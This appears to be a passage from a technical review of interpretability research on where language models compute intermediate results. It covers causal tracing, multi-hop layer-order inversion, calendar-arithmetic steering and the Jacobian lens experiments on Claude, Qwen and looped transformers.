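Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing effect explained at most about 3% of additional variance, when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

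Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that several other layers add to the residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing and editing therefore provide different kinds of evidence. An intervention, including steering, can succeed at a layer other than the one responsible for the behavior in the unmodified model.

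### Questions that need several facts

Some questions require an intermediate answer. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a person would normally identify France and then Paris. If a model takes these steps in successive layers, France should become readable in an earlier layer than Paris.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions that require two to four facts. They used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation vector into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe it, and checked which entities the description named. For questions the model answered correctly, the table gives the average earliest layer at which they could read each answer.

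| Facts needed | Model | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the question's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | GPT-J | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | GPT-J | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | GPT-J | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | Llama 3 8B | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two facts, the averages fit a step-by-step account. With four facts, Llama's final answer became readable before even the first intermediate one, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. GPT-J's averages don't show the final answer becoming readable before the first intermediate one, but they come from only 42 four-fact questions, compared with 275 for Llama. In both models, as the number of facts grew, the final answer more often became readable before at least one intermediate answer.

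The early answer may be a guess, since a question that asks for a continent has at most seven possible answers, however many steps lead to it. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that the accumulated context prompts the model, at the last token, to recall likely answers before it has worked through the chain.

To see whether these early signals matter, they replaced clean activations with corrupted ones and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Corrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than corrupting them at the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama. Inversion was clearest in Llama, so the model where the answer appears earliest at the last token depends less on that early signal. In both models, corrupting deep-layer attention at the last token had clear effects, which grew with the number of facts. The result rules out a fixed order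 in which every intermediate answer must become readable before the final one, but it does not show that Llama solves four-step questions in four layers.

### Calendar arithmetic in three models

Calendar arithmetic allows more control, because the experimenter can vary the inputs and the answer systematically. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) introduced the tasks in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, after finding that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles for the arithmetic.

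Haim and McNamee used prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from January is". Twelve intervals and twelve starting months give 144 prompts. They used similar prompts for days of the week and hours on a clock, and compared only the logits of the possible answers, such as the twelve months. The models' accuracy varied considerably:

| Task | Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
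|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 144 | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| Days | 49 | 86 | 59 | 77 |
| Clock | 144 | 95 | 80 | 76 |

To steer a model from one item $\alpha$ to another item $\alpha'$ at layer $\ell$, they took the average activation for each item at that layer, written here as $\bar h_\ell$, and subtracted the first average from the second:

$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell(\alpha') - \bar h_\ell(\alpha).$$

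To edit the input, Haim and McNamee averaged the activations at the token for each starting month, such as "January" or "May", and added the difference between averages at the month's token. They edited the interval in the same way, in case the overlap between input months and output months affected the result. To edit the output, they grouped the prompts by the model's answer, averaged each group's activations at the last token, and added the difference there.

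They measured success by the change in the model's preference for the new answer $\gamma'$ over the old answer $\gamma$:

$$C(\gamma,\gamma') = [z_{\text{after}}(\gamma') - z_{\text{after}}(\gamma)] - [z_{\text{before}}(\gamma') - z_{\text{before}}(\gamma)],$$

where $z$ is a logit. Suppose the model gives March a logit of 12 and July a logit of 8 for "two months from January". After the experimenter steers January towards May, the logits are 9 and 11. The preference for July has gone from −4 to 2, so $C$ is 6. A positive score does not always mean a changed answer. With final logits of 11 and 10, $C$ would be 3, but the model would still choose March.

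In all three models, input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and output edits in the last third. The days and clock tasks gave the same pattern. Haim and McNamee placed the switch from input to output at the intermediate layer where the curves for interval edits and output edits were closest. With a second, smoothed criterion, the switch points for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of each model's depth. But the tasks share a sentence template and a type of arithmetic, so this agreement is only weak evidence about other kinds of text.

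### Why the curves must cross

Much of this pattern follows from the architecture and the way the steering vectors are built:

- Before the first layer, turning the vector for "January" into the vector for "May" amounts to changing the word, so input edits must work if the model can do the task.
- After the last layer, no attention remains to carry a change from the month to the last token, so input edits must fail.
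- Before the first layer, the last token is "is" in every prompt, so all the averages are identical and the output steering vector is zero.
- After the last layer, the output steering vector is the difference between the average final states for two answers, so adding it should favour the new answer.

The two curves therefore have to cross somewhere, and only the location and the sharpness of the crossing are findings.

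The rise in the output curve is more informative than the fall in the input curve. Suppose the vector at the last token is a sum of separate parts for the starting month $\alpha$, the interval $\beta$ and the answer $\gamma$:

$$h = a_\alpha + b_\beta + c_\gamma.$$

In the full grid of 144 prompts, twelve have the answer March, and these include every starting month and every interval exactly once. The same is true of July. The averages of $a$ and $b$ are therefore the same for both answers, so subtracting the mean activation for March from the mean for July leaves only $c_{\text{July}} - c_{\text{March}}$. If the model has not yet computed the answer, this difference is close to zero, even if both inputs have already reached the last token.

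On this assumption, output edits start to work when the last token starts to contain the answer. The cancellation is less exact when the model makes mistakes, because Haim and McNamee grouped the prompts by the model's own answers. It should be most exact for Llama, which answered 95% of the prompts correctly, and least exact for Qwen, which answered 70% correctly.

### Angles, lengths and predictions

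Haim and McNamee also tested whether the same switch appears in ordinary text. They took sets of 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, either 15 tokens or 500–600 tokens long, that all ended in a full stop. For every pair of excerpts, they measured the distance between the two activation vectors at each layer. They also measured the difference between the model's next-token predictions, using a symmetric version of Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then computed the rank correlation between the activation distances and the prediction differences, much as in RSA.

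The choice of distance matters because vectors can differ in length as well as direction. For two vectors $x$ and $y$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\|x\|\|y\|\cos\theta.$$

Two vectors of lengths 10 and 30 that point the same way are 20 apart, while two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60° are only 10 apart.

At the final full stops, both angle and Euclidean distance gradually became better correlated with the difference in predictions. Haim and McNamee then used the fourth token from the end, which varies between excerpts. Angle at this token had no correlation with the difference in predictions in early layers and a clear positive one after the switch point from the calendar experiments. The correlation for Euclidean distance was negative or absent, and moved towards zero in late layers. When they shuffled the words, angle showed no consistent relationship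 with the difference in predictions.

This comparison matches each token's activations with the prediction made at that same token, which avoids the problem of moving between tokens. The results give mixed support for a sharp switch. The full stops show a gradual change. The later onset for varying tokens fits a switch, but early activations also reflect which word the token is, which could hide a weaker relationship with the prediction. The participation ratio of the full stops does not mark the switch either, since it rises and falls in the early layers and then stays fairly stable.

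Haim and McNamee next tested the effects of direction and length separately in the calendar tasks. They gave a vector either the target's average direction (an angle-only edit) or the target's average length (a length-only edit), and left the other property unchanged. Angle-only edits to outputs worked in the last third of the layers, but angle-only edits to inputs had little effect at any depth. Length-only edits had almost no effect anywhere.

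They suggest an explanation based on the final step. Writing the last vector $h$ as its length $\|h\|$ times a direction $\hat h$, and leaving out the bias terms, gives

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h) = \mathrm{softmax}(\|h\|\,W_U\hat h).$$

The direction determines which token has the highest logit, and the length multiplies all the logits equally. For example, doubling the length would turn logits of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2. The first token would still rank first, but the odds in its favour would rise from 2.7 to 7.4.

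The formula leaves out the rescaling that these models apply just before the unembedding. That step removes the vector's length, so the length of the last vector cannot affect even the model's confidence. Similar rescaling before every attention and MLP block also limits the effect of a length-only edit in earlier layers. If the vectors for different months have similar average lengths, the edit would hardly change anything.

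The failure of angle-only input edits is harder to explain. In the earliest layers, the vector for "January" depends mostly on the word itself. Giving it the direction of "May" should turn it into the vector for "May", apart from a difference in length that the next block's rescaling removes. The original input edit made almost the same change, and it worked. Until this discrepancy is explained, the result is weak evidence that early layers use something other than direction.

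### Token position or depth

The input and output edits also differ in where they are made, since the input edit changes a word in the question and the output edit changes the last token. Once the last token has received the month and the interval, editing "January" can no longer affect the answer, even if the model has not begun the addition. Dumas and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama 2 7B when they replaced the activations at the word to be translated.

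Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, measured when this transfer happens in sums such as "42 + 20 − 15". In the first 15 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, they replaced each token's activations with an average over other sums containing the same token in the same position, which removed any information about the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to the rest of the sum only in the next two layers (15 and 16, counting from zero). After that, every token could attend only to itself and the special token at the start of the prompt.

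The restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. So the numbers can reach the last token halfway through the network, and the rest of the computation can happen there alone. In Llama 3 8B, performance dropped sharply on every task when the last token's attention to the rest of the sum was blocked in layer 15 alone, which indicates that the unrestricted model also uses this route. The answer appeared among the logit lens's top three tokens only from around layer 24, and Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

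If calendar arithmetic followed this timetable, edits to the month's token would lose most of their effect soon after layer 16, well before the answer became readable. Haim and McNamee's crossing, at two-thirds of the network, would be around layer 21. The months could move at a later layer than the numbers in a sum. The later crossing could also result from comparing the two curves, since even a weak input effect would exceed an output effect that stayed near zero until the answer appeared.

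The same layer timing may not hold for other tasks or models, however. The restricted version of Llama 3 8B answered nearly every question like "The sum of 3 and 4 is", but solved almost none of the word problems or Python programs that the full model could. GPT-J and Pythia also needed seven or eight layers of transfer, while Llama needed two.

Early and late edits can also have different effects because different numbers of layers follow them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, steered Llama 3.1 8B around its circle of weekdays in small, equal steps. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, it changed more smoothly. They had expected early layers to represent the day and late layers the output, which fits the two-phase account. But when they steered at layer 2, the contrast between points near a day and points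 between days grew as the effect passed through later layers. An early edit passes through many more layers than a late one, and these can push it towards one of the seven days.

### Holding the token fixed

A better test would make both kinds of edit at the last token. The grid of calendar prompts makes this possible. Averaging the last token's activations over all prompts that start with January, and doing the same for May, gives a steering vector for the starting month that favours no particular answer. An experimenter could add this vector at the last token while the model processes "two months from January":

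- If the month has not arrived, the vector should have little effect, because there is nothing at the last token to distinguish January from May.
- If the month has arrived but the model has not yet used it, the answer should change from March to July.
- If the model has already computed the answer, changing what remains of the month should leave March in place.

Comparing this curve with the one for answer edits would distinguish the layers where the model computes the answer from those where it transfers the inputs to the last token. If month edits work at the last token over a middle range of layers where answer edits do not, then part of Haim and McNamee's first phase is arithmetic at the last token. If that range is short, the model computes the answer almost as soon as the inputs arrive.

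In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) ran a related test on GPT-J. They replaced the output of one MLP or attention block with its output from a second question. The two questions had different answers in one set of experiments and the same answer in the other, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a block carries the numbers, replacing its output should affect the prediction in both cases. If it carries only the result, the replacement should have much less effect when the results match.

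At the last token, attention had its largest effect at layer 13 whether or not the answers matched, so it appears to carry the numbers. The MLP blocks had their largest effect at layers 19 and 20 when the answers differed. The effect at those layers fell sharply when the answers matched, and the largest effects were then at layers 14 to 18. The model therefore turns the numbers into a result at a single token, after attention has moved them there. Stolfo and colleagues replaced what each block adds rather than the whole residual stream, so the experiment also comes closer to showing where the model computes the result.

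Layers 19 and 20 are at relative depths of about .7, close to where output edits start to work in the calendar tasks. This supports part of Haim and McNamee's account, since something changes at the last token around that depth. But it does not support treating all earlier layers as one phase of context processing. In GPT-J, the transfer peaks at layer 13, and the MLP blocks at the last token then process the numbers for several layers before the result appears.

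Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, combined probes, blocked attention and patching in a task with a known formula. They trained three small transformers, each with 10 layers, to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. If $D$ is the position of the digit, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 and rounding down gives 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. The models answered 99.83% of new combinations of number and base correctly.

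Linear probes at the token for $D$ suggested that the models worked through the formula. The probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly at layer 0 and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of .96 at layer 2. The final answer was most readable at the output tokens in layer 9. But some intermediate quantities were already easy to read before training, when the models could not do the task.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output tokens take from the token for $D$. Blocking their attention to it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. Extending the block down to layer 1 reduced accuracy to 35%. Next, they kept the attention in place but replaced the information it carried with that from another question. When the other question had a different $N$ or $B$, the answer never changed. When it had a different $D$, the models gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The output tokens therefore took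 the digit position itself from this token, not $N/B^D$, although a probe could find $N/B^D$ in the same place.

On the input side, this separates the transfer of information from the computation. The output tokens get most of what they need about $D$ in the first few layers, while the answer is most readable at the end. Editing the token for $D$ would probably stop affecting the answer long before the model finished its calculation, so the fall of an input curve can show when useful information is last read from a word, but not when the model finishes processing it. A search for a sparse set of attention routes supported this. It found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$ that met at the output tokens, and models restricted to these routes still answered 93% of questions correctly.

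The study does not complete the test, because Darade and Thorat did not edit the inputs and the result separately at the output tokens or work out how those tokens combine $N$, $B$ and $D$. Their evidence for when the answer forms comes from probes, which their results show can be misleading. Their models are also small and trained on one task. Deciding between the two readings of Haim and McNamee's switch would take month edits at the last token in the same three models.

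## The middle layers of Claude under the Jacobian lens

The calendar experiments changed either the inputs to a calculation or its answer. To study the steps in between, an experimenter can change one that appears in neither. For example, a model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" probably has to identify the spider, although the word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found and changed such steps in Anthropic's Claude models. The steps appeared in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. This is some of the best evidence that models reason between their early layers and their last few. But even within that band, most of the variation in the activations lies outside the part that the Jacobian lens can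 read.

### An average of small effects

Suppose an experimenter makes a tiny change to the residual-stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix that records these effects. Each entry gives the shift in one number of a final vector per unit of change in one number of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer. With $L$ for the final layer, this is

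$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{prompts},\,t' \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how the model uses a concept for that prompt's task. Averaging over prompts leaves the model's general tendency to output certain words when its activations point in a certain direction. The average includes later positions $t'$ because a model may represent a concept for some time before it outputs the word.

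The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The Jacobian lens ranks the whole vocabulary. Replacing its matrix $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens. The tuned lens also uses a matrix for each layer, but each matrix is trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction.

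In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda explains why training the matrix can hide intermediate steps. Suppose the later layers add 10 to the logit of "red" whenever the "Mars" component of an activation exceeds 5, and that in real text this component is always 0 or 8. A linear map fitted to these data will add 1.25 to the "red" logit for each unit of "Mars", so it will show "red" at a layer that contains only "Mars". The derivative of the "red" logit with respect to "Mars" is zero at both 0 and 8, because a tiny change at either value does not cross the threshold, so the Jacobian lens would show only "Mars".

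A similar pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 of a Claude model is 38% of the way through. On a question about the colour of a planet, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 on. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below layer 58.

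On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the steps more reliably than either of the other lenses. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication on two small GPT-2 models, reported a negative result: the logit lens recovered the next token better than the Jacobian lens at 33 of the 34 layers tested. The Jacobian lens's weakness at next-token prediction may explain much of this result, but it explains less well why the lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. The replication did not test intermediate steps.

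The Jacobian lens is built from effects on the model's output, but it can also find concepts that never appear in that output. Nanda's explanation starts from fact recall. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" at "Jordan", before it reaches the word "sport". Many later computations could use that fact, so it helps to store it in one consistent direction. Some of those computations output the word, so the average Jacobian can pick up the shared direction. It may miss a concept that only one specialised part of the network uses.

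### Swapping two concepts

The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is the direction at layer $\ell$ that promotes its token. To exchange concept $a$ for concept $b$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_a \; v_b]$ and changed the activation as follows:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

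The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ finds the mixture of the two directions that comes closest to the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the patched version contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of $h$ at right angles to both directions stays the same.

Splitting a whole activation into concepts is harder because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so many different mixtures of token directions could reproduce the same activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each mixture to a few directions, usually no more than 25, and allow no negative amounts. The J-space is the set of all such mixtures. For example, if three token directions lie in a plane, 120° apart, the J-space is the whole plane when mixtures can use two directions, but only three rays when they can use one.

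The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space. In Claude, this component explains at most about 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

### A band from layer 38 to layer 92

To see how the J-space changes with depth, Gurnee and colleagues listed the similarities between token directions at each layer and compared the lists using CKA. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third, a long middle and a few layers at the end. Other measures changed at similar depths:

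| Measure | Before about layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After about layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slow rise | Steep rise |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence of the top token across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions that the token directions occupy | Small | Large | Rises further |
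| Amplification by the next MLP block, relative to a random direction | About 1 | Up to about 10 | Falls |

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when the lens scores a few tokens far above the rest. If one token in 100 scores 1 and the others score 0, excess kurtosis is about 95. Persistence measures whether the top-scoring tokens stay the same from one position in the text to the next, as a topic would, or change with each word.

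Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace, after a theory of how the human brain shares information. Their five measures all depend on the lens, so they do not independently confirm the band's boundaries. Next-token accuracy also has to rise by the end of any model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the late boundary somewhat after the fact, that some models change more gradually, and that sampling only 25 layers makes the blocks look sharper than they are.

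Open models show a less abrupt change across layers. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the token directions for 1,456 words across 23 language models. Average CKA between models from different families rose steadily from .50 at the first layer to .78 at a relative depth of .87. The unembedding vectors alone gave .64, so the lens directions in the earliest layers are less alike across models than the unembeddings are. The lens may be less accurate further from the output, or the models' early layers may really differ. Averaging over many models could also hide a sharp change in each one.

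### Mixing two countries

Gurnee and colleagues needed evidence for the early boundary that did not come from the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. With 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, they varied $\alpha$ from 0 (all country B) to 1 (all country A). At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

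$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\|h_1 - h_0\|^2}.$$

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a blend with 40% of country A produced an activation about 40% of the way along. From about layer 38, the activation stayed near one end or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. When the blend was most ambiguous, activations for individual sentences clustered around the halfway point in early layers but were close to one country or the other in later layers.

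The test shows that something changes about a third of the way through Claude, independently of the lens. Most of the sharpening happened between layers 21 and 42, so the boundary is less exact than a single layer number suggests. It also may not mark the start of a new kind of processing. In their weekday-steering experiments, Gupta and colleagues found a similar sharpening as an early edit passed through later layers. A blend of two countries could sharpen in the same gradual way without entering anything like a workspace.

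### Changing the intermediate step

The causal experiments are more informative about reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. In another example, the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "the morning light". The edit changed an earlier word as well as the rhyme, as one would expect if the model had planned the line around the rhyme.

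They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement concept at random from the same category as the original. The answer that fit the new concept became the model's top choice in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These numbers alone do not show that the model works in two steps. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might share a general French component, which the model could combine with "capital city" without first identifying the country. Swapping "France" for "China" would then change the answer directly, and swapping the countries should work at similar depths to swapping the capitals. But in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model probably uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

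To find out how much of this depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues needed a representation of the intermediate concept that did not come from the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector held only about 10–15% of its variance. On 90 two-step questions, they swapped each part separately:

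| Part swapped | Trials in which the answer followed the swap (%) |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concepts | 60 |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61 |
| Remainder of the averaged vector | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6 |

The last row shows that later layers turn some of the remainder back into J-space content, and that blocking this route removes nearly all of the remainder's influence on the answer. The J-space part is therefore much more important for these questions than its share of the variance suggests. The result also implies that the layers do useful work on information outside the J-space, since they have to convert it.

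If Claude stores a concept in one shared form, the same edit should affect many kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 country trials and none of the 48 number trials. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that do not match the tokens for those numbers.

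### Twenty-one, forty-two, forty-nine

The lens can show when each intermediate result appears in a multi-step calculation. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The lens's top tokens did not include 21, 42 or 49 in the first third of the network. All three rose together through the early part of the band and separated around layer 71, where 21 reached the top of the ranking. It was followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 in the final layers.

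Gurnee and colleagues checked this order without the lens. They averaged activations over many sums with a different first result and subtracted the average for sums whose first result was 21. Adding the difference to the residual stream changed the answer only around layer 71. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79 and for 49 only in the last few layers.

Together, these results come close to locating a computation. The edit for 21 fails before layer 71, which suggests that the model has not yet computed 21 in a usable form. It fails in later layers because the model has already used the result.

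In Sonnet 4.5, swaps on the same sum showed that later layers operate on these numbers. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. If "63" had just pushed the model towards one answer, both swaps would have had the same result. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and changing it to "tripled" gave 70, or 21 × 3 + 7. But swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so apparently the first addition takes place outside the J-space and only its result enters.

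These steps happen late for a supposed middle stage. The band covers more than half of the network, and the sum runs from about layer 71 to the output. This timing roughly matches the calendar experiments in much smaller models, where edits to the answer began to work about two-thirds of the way through the network.

### What Claude can do without the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a range of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for any tokens among the intact model's ten most likely outputs, so that the model could still produce its next word.

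Even the heaviest version, which covered the widest range of layers, barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were acceptable, extract answers from a passage and pick the odd one out. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held results it would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

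Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a split between automatic and flexible processing. But most of the tasks on which performance held up only require the model to choose from given options or copy from the prompt, while most of those on which it fell require the model to produce new words. Trivia and multiple-choice questions can test the same facts, yet only performance on trivia declined. The lens directions are defined as those that promote words, so removing them may partly damage the model's ability to produce text more than a few tokens ahead. Exempting the likely next tokens reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

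Other experiments avoid the problem by using the same text for different tasks. When the model read a Spanish passage and was asked to name a famous author in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. Across eight passages, the answers to questions changed to match the swap almost every time, while the continuations hardly changed.

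The separation was even clearer for line lengths. When Claude continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no character counts. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the same edit did not move the line break. The model can therefore compute and use a number without representing it in the J-space.

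If "main computation" means most of the processing, these results do not show that it happens in the J-space. Fluent writing, line lengths, much classification and at least one addition do not seem to depend on the J-space. Its small share of the variance does not show how much of the processing happens there, because variance only measures how much activations differ. But when Gurnee and colleagues traced how the J-space contents of a sum affected the output, most of the influence passed through the part of the activations outside the J-space.

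The phrase fits better if it means combining intermediate results into an answer that is not in the prompt. The swaps show that Claude does this between the early layers and the last few. Even then, attention and MLP blocks combine the results, while the J-space holds them. As Nanda points out, the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about the algorithm that produces them.

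The early and late parts of the band also have different functions. The model was given a sentence that implied France without naming it. In one task it had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from layers 38 to 54 had almost no effect on the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The early part of the band therefore helps the model take the concept into account, and the late part helps it say the word.

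### Replications on Qwen

Nanda finds the evidence for a working memory of intermediate results convincing, but is less sure about its detailed structure and whether it is the same across models. Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, using a lens fitted to only 25 prompts. Using so few prompts should matter little, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses.

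The replication found intermediate words in multilingual prompts and the intended word behind a misspelling. Nanda's caution about English tokens in lens readouts applies here too. When the model had to choose an item from a category and name it, swapping the item had a weak effect in the expected direction. The CKA blocks were less clearly separated than in Claude. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands, two or three of them within the workspace.

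The tests most relevant to reasoning did not replicate. For two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the apparent success could have come from the overlap between concepts such as "France" and "Paris". The poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda suggests that the two-step questions may have been too easy, and that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the other failures. For now, the evidence for step-by-step computation in the band comes mainly from Claude.

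Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, had more success with the same Qwen model. Swapping one concept across many kinds of question worked in 42% of trials, close to the 40% in Claude. Swapping the intermediate concept in two-step questions worked in 52%, although the unedited model answered only 63% of these questions correctly. However, a success rate alone cannot rule out the overlap that Nanda found.

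### Models that repeat their layers

Wang and Reid's main experiments test whether a workspace belongs to a particular part of the network. They used looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. Ouro-2.6B passes through its 48 layers four times and is trained so that the unembedding can read the vector at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that was repeated 16 times in these experiments, and two closing layers.

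In each of Ouro's four loops, the lens found more content between layers 24 and 40 than in the other layers. One pass through the model therefore has four such bands instead of one in the middle. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the band in the first loop contained words for footwear, and the band in the second contained "Italy".

Swapping a concept in the second, third and fourth loops together changed Ouro's answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21–29% for a swap in any one loop. When a swap in the second loop alone failed, the answer implied by the new concept had a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop but fell to 44 by the end of the fourth. The original answer returned to first place because the later loops had recomputed the original concept from the text. A failed edit at one depth is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use that depth,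 since later processing can undo the edit.

Huginn had no fixed band. A lens could reliably read content only in the one or two repetitions before the point it was aimed at. When Wang and Reid used a lens for the end of every repetition, the amount of content stayed roughly level through most of the repetitions and jumped in the final layers. Content had seemed to build up with depth when they used lenses aimed at four points, because the distance between each layer and its lens's target varied.

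Both looped models are small, and they differ from Qwen and from each other in training as well as architecture, so looping alone may not explain the differences in their results. But the problem with distance also affects Claude, because all its layers share a target near the end of the network and the earliest layers are farthest from it.

### Could the lens miss early computation?

Averaging could cause the lens to miss early content. Suppose an early direction raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, depending on what later layers do. The direction matters in every context, but its average effect is zero, so the lens cannot detect it. The more layers there are between the direction and the output, the more its effect can vary from prompt to prompt. But distance does not always prevent a readout. In Qwen, Wang and Reid recovered "Italy"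 across 39 layers, even though the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time.

In Claude, the lens can detect content that isn't influencing the next token, although Wang and Reid also argue that it cannot. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". Because the lens averages over many texts, it can detect a concept that usually affects the output even when that concept has no effect in the current text. It is more likely to miss information that rarely leads to a particular word, such as a partial parse, or a concept that takes several tokens to write. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that "photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot".

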